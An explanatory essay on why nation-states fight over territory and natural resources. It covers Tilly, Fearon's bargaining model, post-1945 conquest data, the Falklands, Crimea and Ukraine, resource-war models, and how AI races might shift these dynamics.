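# Rivalry between nation-states over wealth, land and resources, and how AI could intensify it

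## States, sovereignty and why rivals sometimes fight

Countries compete for land, raw materials and the industries that make them rich. They compete mostly through trade, investment, tariffs and diplomacy, but some governments have gone to war for territory or the resources under it. Political scientists find these wars puzzling because fighting destroys some of the wealth that both sides want.

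Governments have recently begun competing for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises the US Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes that recommendation as one sign of an American belief that a race with China has already begun, and warns that such a race could set off a war. Judging that warning requires some idea of why states fight, and the theory on that question is much older than AI.

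### States, taxes and armies

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) described national states as fairly centralised organisations whose officials claim, with varying success, to control the main means of violence among the people of a large, continuous territory. Sovereignty adds to that physical control a recognised claim to final legal authority over the territory, free from outside rule. A sovereign government decides who may mine, drill or build on its land and taxes what they earn, and as a rule no treaty binds it without its consent. The position of a border therefore determines which state's law governs a copper mine and which government earns revenue from it. Members of the United Nations have promised in its Charter not to change borders by force (scholars call this expectation the territorial integrity norm), but a government with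 valid legal title can still lose the land.

Tilly thought that war had shaped European states. A lord who wanted to beat his rivals needed men, food, weapons and money. To take these from the population regularly, he needed tax collectors, courts and account keepers. The same apparatus helped him disarm the magnates in his territory who kept their own armies. When taxes fell short he borrowed, which gave him a reason to favour merchants and bankers with money to lend, and they expected protection against their own rivals in return. The French national debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, or about eighteen years of royal revenue, and Tilly attributed the increase to borrowing for war. Taxes also rose in wartime and rarely fell all the way back afterwards. British taxes, for example, rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

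Tilly borrowed arithmetic from the economic historian Frederic Lane to show who gained. If a prince needs to spend 50 million pounds to hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects but collects 75 million in taxes, he keeps 25 million. If one of his merchants pays 10 pounds in tax for safe access to world markets while a foreign competitor pays 15 to a less efficient prince, the merchant is 5 pounds ahead, and the prince can increase that lead by attacking the competitor. Tilly compared the arrangement to a protection racket because governments often charge their subjects for protection from dangers they helped create.

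This account is one source of the idea that states exist to protect and extend wealth, but it supports a somewhat narrower claim. Tilly's rulers wanted capital to pay for armies, and they did not set out to build national states. They protected property partly in exchange for loans and taxes. Ordinary people who resisted also won guarantees of rights and representative assemblies, which then limited what rulers could do. Tilly drew the pattern from a few centuries of Western European history, and he admitted that the essay offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". His account works better as a hypothesis about where states came from than as a description of what every modern government wants.

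### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Tilly noted that before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear. No higher authority could protect it. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. Anarchy in this sense does not mean chaos, since states still sign treaties and mostly keep them.

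Anarchy can lead to conflict even between governments that want only to be left alone. In 1950 John Herz called this problem the security dilemma. What one state does to be safer makes another less safe and provokes a response. A government that fears invasion buys tanks. Its neighbour sees that the tanks could also be used to attack, so it buys its own, which confirms the first government's fear. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the strength of this spiral depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Fortresses, for example, cannot be used to invade, so they alarm neighbours less. The dilemma is most dangerous when technology favours the attacker and looks the same whatever its owner intends. Jervis held that geography and technology affect both variables, so a new technology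 can make the dilemma worse or better even if nobody's intentions change.

Realists and liberals have long disagreed about how far states can escape the dilemma. Realists expect rivalry to persist for as long as anarchy does. A friendly government may fall and a partner may become an enemy, so prudent leaders watch their relative strength even while they trade. Liberals answer that trade gives both sides something to lose, that institutions let governments monitor one another and make cheating less rewarding, and that democracy moves the decision closer to the people who would bear the burdens of a war. None of these restraints is certain to prevent war. Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another in 1914. Established democracies have seldom if ever fought each other, but for much of the time that there have been many of them, they also shared an adversary in the Soviet Union. In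 *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Jervis thought that people misread the quarrel between realists and the neoliberals who stress institutions. In his view, the two schools disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states seek security, rather than about how much conflict there is.

### Why a deal should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but does not by itself explain why wars happen. Fighting brings losses even to the winner, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome that the war would produce. A theory of war therefore has to explain what prevents that agreement.

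In his model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as a stretch of land, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also imposes losses of a on A and b on B, measured on the same scale, so A can expect p − a from war and B can expect 1 − p − b. A peaceful settlement gives A some share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the settlement if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means that x is less than p + b. Both states therefore prefer any share between p − a and p + b to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width a + b, so it exists whenever war causes any losses.

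Suppose states A and B both want a piece of land worth 1. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war for it, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, which is 0.2 less in total than the land is worth. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the land is better than war for both. If A were much stronger, B would have to accept less, but some settlements would still be better than war for both.

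The costs a and b are measured relative to the prize, so the same number of deaths counts as a small cost if the stakes are enormous and a ruinous one if they are trivial. The result also assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the disputed good is divisible. Fearon thought none of these assumptions particularly strong. He also treated each state as a single rational actor, which leaves out leaders who misjudge things badly and leaders who enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. He regarded both as important causes of war in practice, but he wanted to find out what could still produce a war without them.

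### Why bargaining fails anyway

One explanation is private information: each government knows things about its own forces and determination that its rival does not. Suppose that in the example A puts its chance of victory at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no deal is acceptable to both. With these costs, this happens whenever A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than 0.2.

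Even rational rivals often cannot settle a disagreement about who would win a war by sharing information, because each has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could defeat Japan and saw no need to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan's chances were about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians supposed, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them so. If Japan had revealed its plans as proof, it would have lost its advantage.

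Uncertainty about an opponent's resolve can also lead to war, even when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and thinks the higher figure is twice as likely. A can safely demand 0.7. If it demands 0.9, it has a two-thirds chance of getting 0.9 and a one-third chance of a war worth 0.5 to it, for an average of about 0.77. A rational A therefore makes the larger demand, despite the one-in-three chance of a war that neither side wants. Asking B does not help, because B would claim to be ready to fight in either case. When the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador in July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the German state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To make a threat credible, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising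 troops, and such steps themselves create a danger of war.

A commitment problem arises when both sides know of a deal that beats fighting, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. In one version, each side gains an advantage by attacking first. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each happily shoot the other in the back. If A's chance of winning in the earlier example is 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A will hold back only for a share above 0.65 and B only if A takes less than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubted that this problem alone had caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals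 both sides would accept, which makes every other obstacle to agreement worse. The inability to make credible promises also underlies preventive war, which a state starts now for fear that its rival will be stronger later.

Land can create a version of this problem because it can be a source of military power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both had clearly wished to avoid. The Golan Heights pose the same problem, since whoever holds the high ground will have a stronger position in the next negotiation. But if the parties can hand over such a territory in small pieces, they can keep adjusting the deal as the odds change. War becomes rational only where even the smallest possible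 transfer would sharply raise one side's chances of winning a war.

The remaining explanation is that some goods cannot be divided. Only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which one it should be set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found this the least convincing of his explanations, because governments can nearly always add money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain before he went to war over it. Land has usually become indivisible because of nationalism and domestic politics. Powell (2006) rejected the explanation altogether. He argued that a bargaining range still exists when the good is indivisible, and he emphasized commitment problems instead, in which large and rapid shifts of power can wreck a settlement.

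The liberal restraints fit this bargaining account fairly well. Trade gives both sides more to lose from war, which widens the range of settlements they would both prefer to fighting. Institutions that inspect and report reduce what each side can hide. An elected leader who publicly threatens war and then backs down loses support at home, which makes the threat more believable. None of this changes the anarchy that realists emphasise, but it could change how often bargaining breaks down.

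The evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. Fearon offered his historical cases as illustrations. He also noted that if hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders should respond to a rival's firmness by lowering their estimate of their own chances of winning, but he knew of no clear case in which they had. Plain misjudgement may explain more than private information does.

### Where AI could enter the model

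AI could change the value of what the two sides are fighting over. If it doubled that value and the destruction stayed the same, the costs in the example would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 each, and the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65. A deal would still be possible, but a disagreement of 0.15 about who would win would now be enough to rule one out, though it would not have been under the old range. On the other hand, Rendall and colleagues mention that growth driven by AGI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict.

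A change in the odds of victory does not by itself give either side a reason to fight. If AI raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8 and both sides knew it, the range of deals they both prefer to war would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 and stay the same width. B would get a worse deal but would still have no reason to fight. The risk of war rises when the sides disagree about the new odds, when one of them sees the change coming, or when the technology gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers and so cancel out a nuclear deterrent. In a 2025 essay they cite, Fearon argued that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by an AI far more capable than people.

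Machines that replace soldiers could lower a and b, the amounts each side expects to lose by fighting, which would narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A full war between two nuclear powers would still be enormously destructive, so this effect matters more for small wars and attacks on weaker states.

AI may most directly disturb what each side knows about the other. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, at least roughly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025), an online essay that applies Fearon's model to AI, observes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not its algorithms, and that developers may keep their best systems to themselves. Even a government that knew its rival's test scores would have no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a probability of victory. Goldstein makes this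 point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* about a war between humans and AI systems, but it applies equally to two governments. AI might also help inspectors monitor arms agreements. OscarD thinks more openness would probably lower the risk of war, though a government that discovers how far ahead its rival is could become more frightened.

AI could also change what states can credibly promise. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work, might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. OscarD puts the chance of this above 50 per cent if one country develops superintelligence alone, a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. A state in that position could break any earlier treaty without fear of punishment, so rivals would have little reason to trust its promises beforehand. Giving up the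 chips that run AI, like giving up the Finnish islands, would change the next round of bargaining. But chips, unlike high ground, can be handed over in small numbers, and gradual transfers should help a bargain hold. By Fearon's logic, the danger therefore depends on whether AI increases a state's power in steps or in one jump. Rendall and colleagues raise the hope that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, and OscarD suggests reliable lie detection for leaders, or an AI that refuses to help its own government subdue others. A rival would need to verify from outside that the AI would refuse, and to trust the government that trained it not to retrain it.

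## Wars over territory before and after 1945

Conflicts over territory are more likely to turn violent and to recur than conflicts over other issues, according to research cited in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims* (Hensel and Frederick, 2017). Yet by Fearon's reasoning, land should be fairly easy to bargain over, because governments can divide it, sell it or exchange it for something else.

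The political scientists Paul Senese and John Vasquez offered the best-known explanation in *The Steps to War* (2008). They treated a dispute over land as the underlying cause of many wars, and the way leaders handle it as the immediate cause. Such disputes tend to stay unresolved, and they create groups in both countries that oppose any concession. Leaders then follow the standard realist advice for preventing war, which is to look for allies or build up their armies. The rival responds in kind, in a spiral known as the security dilemma. Its hardliners gain influence, and compromise becomes harder. In Senese and Vasquez's analysis, alliances and arms buildups made war more likely.

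Most of the evidence comes from lists of militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Researchers sort the disputes by subject and compare how often each kind became a war. Vasquez and Marie Henehan did this for 1816 to 1992 and found that disputes over territory were more likely to lead to war than disputes over a state's policies or its form of government. However, most militarised disputes, including most of those over territory, end without a war.

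The comparison has weaknesses. Most territorial disputes are between neighbours, whose armies can reach each other most easily, so part of the effect may come from distance. Governments also choose which disputes to militarise. If they threaten force over land only when they already care enough to fight, but do so more casually over fishing or trade, the listed disputes will make territorial disagreements look more dangerous than they usually are. A government that expects a war will also look for allies and weapons, so an arms race could be a sign of a coming war as well as a cause of it.

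Hensel and Frederick avoid part of the selection problem by starting at an earlier stage, with data on territorial claims between 1816 and 2001. They count a claim when a recognised government explicitly calls for annexing another state's land, whether or not it ever threatens force. Claims became more common during the nineteenth century as empires expanded, peaked around the First World War, and then declined and levelled off. The number of states rose steeply after 1945 as colonies became independent, so the average number of claims per state has fallen sharply over the past century.

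### From whole countries to small pieces of land

Before 1945 a government could reasonably fear that a stronger neighbour would abolish its state. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, calls it "state death" when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another, as Korea did when Japan annexed it in the early twentieth century. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died about once every three years, even though there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

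Annexations of whole states became rare after 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990 before an American-led coalition drove it out. More often, an invader replaced a government without moving the border. The Soviet Union did this in Hungary in 1956, and Vietnam did it in Cambodia in 1978, leaving the border unchanged apart from some disputed islands. The United States also invaded Afghanistan and Iraq and toppled their governments without claiming any land. Fazal considers such invasions different in aim from annexations, but neither better nor worse.

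Estimates of the decline in conquest as a whole depend a good deal on what researchers count. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) collects the competing figures. Mark Zacher calculated that 27 per cent of conflicts between 1951 and 2000 led to a redistribution of territory, compared with 67 to 90 per cent in earlier half-centuries. Boaz Atzili counted only foreign military conquests of a state's homeland and found just one between 1974 and 2000. When Dan Altman applied the same coding rules to every period, Zacher's figure for 1951 to 2000 rose from 27 to 59 per cent, which still shows a decline, but a much smaller one.

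Altman's data are the most thorough attempt to settle the matter. He defines a land grab as a seizure of territory by a state that intends to keep control of it. This excludes raids, as well as invasions meant only to change a government. He counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Intent is difficult to code because coders must infer it from what governments said and did, and a state may decide to stay only after its troops have arrived.

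*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) showed that attempts to conquer entire states had become very rare, while attempts to take parts of states had remained far more common than earlier scholars thought. The share of conquest attempts aimed at uninhabited land rose from 28 per cent before 1980 to 60 per cent afterwards, and the share aimed at land without a garrison rose from 31 to 60 per cent.

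Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) draws on 175 attempts to take territory between 1918 and 2024, an average of fewer than two a year. As the Dickey Center's notice *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises the argument, states that wanted land before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, whereas states now more often seize a small area first and then try to avoid war. Altman calls this a fait accompli, a quick, limited seizure made in the hope that the victim will accept it rather than fight. It has become the main form of conquest, though miscalculated seizures have set off many of the wars since 1945.

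### How a fait accompli succeeds or fails

In a fait accompli, the attacker takes what it wants instead of making an offer, and the victim must either accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, war was worth 0.5 to state A and 0.3 to state B. Suppose A now holds 0.55 of the disputed land and B holds 0.45. If A grabs another 0.1, B is left with 0.35, which is still better than war, so B will probably give in. If A grabs 0.2, B is left with 0.25 and does better by fighting.

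The attacker therefore has to guess how much it can take. If A wrongly believes that war would inflict losses of 0.2 on B rather than 0.1, it will expect B to tolerate the larger grab. B fights instead, and A gets a war worth 0.5 to it, less than the 0.55 it already had. The example leaves out some things that matter in practice. A victim may fight over a loss it could bear for fear that accepting one seizure will invite another, and a seizure can itself improve the attacker's position in a war.

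Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 succeeded in this narrow sense. Protests had driven Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, out of Kyiv in February, and the government that replaced him was only days old. Russia already had a naval base on the peninsula. Soldiers without insignia took control of the regional parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases, while Moscow at first denied that they were Russian troops. The occupation authorities held a referendum on 16 March, and Russia announced the annexation two days later. Ukraine then withdrew its forces with hardly any fighting. Crimea had about two million inhabitants and a Ukrainian garrison, which made it a much riskier target than most in Altman's data, but Ukraine was in no condition to resist, and Western governments responded mainly with sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

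Argentina made a similar bet on the Falkland Islands and lost. Its military government, led by General Leopoldo Galtieri, landed troops on 2 April 1982. The islands had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and a small detachment of British marines, and lay nearly 13,000 kilometres from Britain. The Argentine leaders expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, but it sent a naval task force and retook the islands by 14 June. The war killed 649 Argentine and 255 British service personnel, as well as three islanders, and Galtieri fell from power within days of the surrender. By the usual measures of population, defences and distance, the Falklands were a safer target than Crimea, but Argentina misjudged Britain's willingness to fight, which those measures don't capture.

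### Why large conquests became rare

Many scholars credit the decline in territorial conquest since 1945 to the territorial integrity norm, which forbids states from taking each other's land by force. Zacher dates the norm's emergence to 1919–1945, its acceptance to 1945–1975 and its institutionalisation to the years since. Fazal thinks it rests mainly on self-interest. Leaders after the Second World War knew that most conflicts had been about land, and the United States, by then much stronger than its allies, saw enforcing the norm as a way to keep the world stable. Newly independent countries wrote similar rules into the charters of regional organisations. Some governments now obey the norm because they want no more land or cannot imagine taking any, and others obey because they fear punishment.

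The norm may also have done some harm. Fazal cites Atzili's argument that rulers of weak states did not have to defend their borders because those borders were safe. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could focus on extracting his country's resources for personal gain partly because he did not need a strong army at the frontier.

Hensel and Frederick tested the norm in their conference paper by counting treaties with at least five members that oblige states to respect one another's territory. Some of these treaties forbid only violent transfers of land, as the Covenant of the League of Nations did in 1919. Others, which spread from the 1960s, require respect for a neighbour's territorial integrity in general. As these general obligations spread, new territorial claims became less likely. The narrower obligations were associated with more new claims, perhaps because states signed the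 first of them in the turbulent years between the world wars.

The norm's effect on the use of force was mixed. On three of the six measures that Hensel and Frederick used, a stronger norm made existing claims significantly less likely to end through military action, and a fourth showed an effect in the same direction. But they found no consistent reduction in how often states threatened or used force over those claims, and on two measures the use of force increased. So the norm may discourage governments from claiming land and make conquest less likely to settle a dispute, without making the remaining disputes more peaceful. The test cannot fully separate the norm's effect from the effects of other changes over the same decades.

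Altman doubts that the norm deserves much of the credit. If governments had come to regard taking land as wrong in itself, small seizures should have become rarer along with large ones, and they did not. He concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, and he sees the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline rather than its cause. A defender of the norm could reply that a rule can prevent serious violations without preventing minor ones, but small seizures have continued, which makes it hard to say that states treat all borders as fixed.

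O'Mahoney accepts Altman's data and offers a broader explanation, arguing that governments stopped accepting war as a legitimate way to settle disputes. After Frederick II of Prussia defeated Austria, he gained rights over Silesia in a 1742 treaty. Maria Theresa of Austria later fought to win the province back, but she treated the transfer as a legal fact. When Israel captured land from Egypt, Syria and Jordan in 1967, other governments refused to accept that victory gave it legal rights there.

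Several practices changed at about the same time, and a norm about borders alone would not explain all the changes. O'Mahoney reports Fazal's estimates that states declared war in about 65 per cent of nineteenth-century wars and in 9 per cent of those after 1945. Peace treaties accompanied more than 70 per cent of wars between states before 1950 and only 15 per cent afterwards. According to O'Mahoney, governments avoid calling their actions war and justify them in other ways, usually as self-defence. They also choose uses of force that look less like war, such as seizing an empty island. Other governments then refuse to recognise the gains. O'Mahoney counted 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which governments considered refusing recognition, and in ten of these they continued to refuse it.

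India took Goa from Portugal by force in 1961 and justified the conquest as the end of colonial rule, and other governments soon accepted it. Argentina tried the same justification for the Falklands, but it failed. Non-recognition can have practical effects. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Zacher counted the result as evidence against the territorial integrity norm. O'Mahoney points out that only Turkey recognises the separate state in the north of the island, which therefore cannot trade directly with the European Union.

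The theory's breadth is appealing but also something of a problem, because the illegitimacy of war can explain both why a government avoids war and why a government that invades calls the invasion something else. The theory predicts more firmly that other countries will refuse to recognize conquests, even when they do nothing to reverse them.

Nuclear weapons are a simpler explanation for the behaviour of the great powers. Fazal herself says that the horrors of the Second World War and the arrival of the nuclear age gave them reason to avoid another such war. In the bargaining model, the prospect of such heavy losses makes the bargaining range very wide. Nuclear weapons explain less about why countries with neither a nuclear arsenal nor a nuclear ally, of which there are many, also rarely try to annex a neighbour. Nor have they prevented small seizures. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan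 had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held positions near Kargil, in Kashmir. India fought to recover the ground, and Pakistan eventually withdrew. A nuclear arsenal may even encourage a limited seizure if the attacker thinks the victim will be too afraid of escalation to respond.

These explanations are largely compatible. Nuclear weapons can explain why the strongest states are cautious with each other, and the illegitimacy of war can explain how governments justify force and why they refuse to recognise its results. The evidence for a separate norm against changing borders is weaker than the norm's reputation suggests, mainly because small conquests have continued.

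### Why states seize land of little value

Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that since 1945 the most valuable places have largely not attracted the most seizures, contrary to what we would expect if states fought for land mainly to get richer. Neither the material value of disputed land nor the ethnic ties of its inhabitants explains most of the escalation. States more often seize territory, they write, "to be seen seizing it".

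Altman and Lee attribute many of these attempts to military officers' ambition. An officer who takes a disputed hill or island may win promotion or political office, even if the land is worthless to the country. This incentive is stronger where the military has more political power. Altman's book adds national image and domestic politics as motives. The Falklands invasion fits this pattern fairly well. Argentina's rulers were military officers who faced an economic crisis and protests at home, and the navy's commander, Admiral Jorge Anaya, had pressed for the invasion. Many Argentines cheered the landing, including some who opposed the government.

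Fearon's model leaves out motives of this kind because it treats each state as a single actor, but an officer can have reasons to order a land seizure that makes no sense for the state. The argument also suggests why disputes over even poor land can be so dangerous. A worthless rock can become a matter of national honour, and hardliners can use any concession over it against the government.

Deterrence could explain the finding. Valuable places usually have people living in them and soldiers guarding them, so a state hoping to avoid war will leave them alone. Most seizures would then be of land worth little, even if every government would prefer richer land. Some nearly worthless islands also support claims to oil or gas under the surrounding sea. Material value may therefore affect what governments want more than what they dare to take. Even so, the finding weakens any simple prediction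 that more valuable land will bring more wars, including predictions based on how AI might change the price of land and minerals. A higher price gives other states more reason to want a place, but it also gives the owner more reason to defend it.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 looked much more like the conquests before 1945. Russia attacked on several fronts from the start, including an advance on the capital, and sought far more than an undefended strip of land. President Vladimir Putin had said in 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state", and days before the invasion he claimed that Russia had created it.

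In the first weeks of the war, Fazal compared the possible outcomes by how much each would damage the norm against conquest. A puppet government in Kyiv would be a disaster for Ukrainians, but it would not violate the norm, because Ukraine would keep its borders. If Russia absorbed Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk and other countries acquiesced, the norm would weaken but survive. Annexing the whole country would, she thought, come close to destroying it. She also thought a small violation that everyone accepts could do more harm in the long run than a large one that they reject, and she suspected that the weak Western response over Crimea had emboldened Putin.

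Russia's formal claims fell between the second and third of Fazal's outcomes. The attack on Kyiv failed, and in September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed the regions of Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, none of which it fully controlled. With Crimea, Russia now claimed five Ukrainian regions. These claims do not show how much more Putin wanted. The march on Kyiv is consistent with a plan to annex the whole country or to install an obedient government.

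Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that the norm could not stop a determined great power, and it counts against the idea that large conquests had ended for good. The reaction of other countries is more encouraging. In October 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to reject the annexations. Just before the invasion, Kenya's ambassador to the UN had argued for accepting inherited borders, although European empires had drawn Kenya's own. Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia and armed Ukraine, but they did not send their armies to expel the invader as they had in Kuwait. Fazal thought that defending the norm was probably not worth a third world war. Russia's nuclear weapons thus helped protect an attempt at conquest, although scholars often credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace.

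Much of this fits O'Mahoney's account. Russia called the invasion a "special military operation" and justified the annexations by referendums rather than by right of conquest. Almost no other governments recognised the results, but Ukrainians in the occupied areas still lived under Russian occupation. Putin also seems to have badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight, much as Argentina's generals had misjudged Britain.

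### How common interstate war is now

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden keeps the most widely used count of armed conflicts. It counts a conflict as active if fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year, and as a war if it kills at least 1,000. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists 65 active conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946, and 13 of them were wars. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Conflicts between governments and armed groups, such as civil wars, remain much more common and made up the other 57.

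In 2025, one interstate war killed more people in battle than all other conflicts combined. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62 per cent of the world total for battle-related deaths. That total excludes about 76,500 people whom governments and armed groups killed in deliberate attacks on civilians, most of them in Sudan.

Interstate conflict has risen, but the total of eight is small enough that a single regional crisis can change it a lot. Rustad (2026) notes that Israel alone was involved in three of the international conflicts, in *Conflict Trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report based on the Uppsala data. *Global trends in armed conflict*, a chapter from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, counts only six interstate conflicts in 2025, up from three the year before. SIPRI groups some of Iran's opponents together, which may explain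 part of the difference. The world also has far more states than it had in 1946, and therefore many more pairs of states that could fight.

These counts do not measure how many governments were trying to take land. PRIO lists renewed violence between India and Pakistan, clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan, and several confrontations connected to Israel, Iran and Yemen. Rustad reports that several dormant border conflicts turned violent in 2025. Israel and Iran, however, share no border and were not fighting over one. The same is true of the United States and Iran, whose war followed in 2026. The figures therefore support the claim that states have become more willing to fight one another, but they do not yet show that states have gone back to conquering whole countries.

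## When countries fight over natural resources

Scarcity alone does not explain why a country would go to war over raw materials, because it can usually buy the oil or copper it lacks, and invasion is expensive. Many people nonetheless expect countries to fight more often as raw materials run short, an idea with a long history. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1921 study by John Bakeless, who argued that fourteen of the twenty major wars between 1878 and 1918 had significant economic causes, often conflicts over resources. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force against any outside power that tried to control the Persian Gulf.

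### When seizing becomes cheaper than buying

Acemoglu and three other economists modeled that decision. In their model, an importer has none of a resource, such as oil, and an exporter owns a fixed stock of it. Each year the importer chooses how much to spend on weapons and then either buys oil or attacks. An attack captures some of the remaining oil and destroys the rest. The more heavily the importer has armed, the larger the share it captures. Every year of peace leaves less oil in the ground.

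If nobody could attack, the price of the resource would rise at the rate of interest, which economists call Hotelling's rule. An oil company can sell a barrel now and put the money in a bank, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later, and it will do some of each only if both choices earn the same. The importer pays a higher price each year for a smaller quantity, so its total bill could go up or down.

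The result depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Drivers who have no alternative to petrol cut back only a little, so their elasticity is well below 1. In the model's standard case, the price is proportional to x^(−1/σ), where x is the quantity of oil and σ is the elasticity, and the total value of the oil is proportional to x^(1−1/σ). If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the total value doubles. If the elasticity is 2, halving the supply raises the price by about 41 per cent, and the total value falls by about 30 per cent.

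In the simplest version of the model, an importer that arms enough captures all the oil and saves the money it would have spent buying it. Suppose that buying all the remaining oil would cost 100 billion dollars and a war would cost 150 billion, so the importer buys. Once half the oil is gone, buying the rest would cost 200 billion if the importer's elasticity of demand is 0.5, which makes war the cheaper option. If the elasticity is 2, buying the rest would cost about 71 billion, so the importer has less reason to fight than it had at the beginning. Scarcity therefore makes war more tempting only when buyers find the resource hard to replace.

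Oil seems to be on the dangerous side of this line. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.1 for the short-run elasticity of oil demand, and a higher long-run figure that is still below 1. But demand could become more elastic if engineers find a good substitute, because buyers would no longer have to accept whatever the seller charges.

The outcome in the model is worse when many small companies own the oil. If they expect an invasion in ten years, each company will try to sell all its oil before then, since it would lose whatever it had left. Their sales run down the stock sooner, which gives the importer a reason to attack earlier, and the companies respond by selling even faster. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If nothing limits how fast the companies can pump, the importer attacks at the start. If there is a limit, they pump at full capacity until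 the war comes. This happens however terrible the war would be for the exporting country, because no single company can prevent it by holding back.

This result depends on neither country being able to make a binding promise, and on the importer being able to capture a large enough share of the oil. Both countries might be better off if the importer could rule out an attack for good, but nothing would make it keep that promise once the oil became scarce. If fighting would ruin most of the oil, the model predicts permanent peace, even when demand is inelastic.

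### How the owner can prevent a war or provoke one

In the second half of the model, the exporter's government regulates its companies' oil sales. Each year it offers the importer a quantity and a price, and the importer can accept or attack. When demand is inelastic, the government slows extraction below the rate given by Hotelling's rule. A larger stock is worth less in total, so the importer gains less by seizing it and spends less on weapons. If a war would be disastrous enough for the exporter, its government will always offer terms that the importer prefers to fighting, and it can avoid a war that competing companies would have caused.

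Regulation can also have the opposite effect, because the exporter's government cannot commit to next year's terms. The importer will get a good price only while it could profitably attack, so it has to stay armed every year, whereas in a competitive market it would arm only if it meant to fight. The exporter pays for these weapons indirectly, since every offer has to leave the importer at least as well off as a war would. Suppose such offers cost the exporter 10 billion dollars a year. At 5 per cent interest, that equals a single loss of 200 billion. An exporter that expects to lose 150 billion in a war would do better to stop making acceptable offers and let the importer attack. The problem is worse when several importers compete for the same oil, because each also arms against the others.

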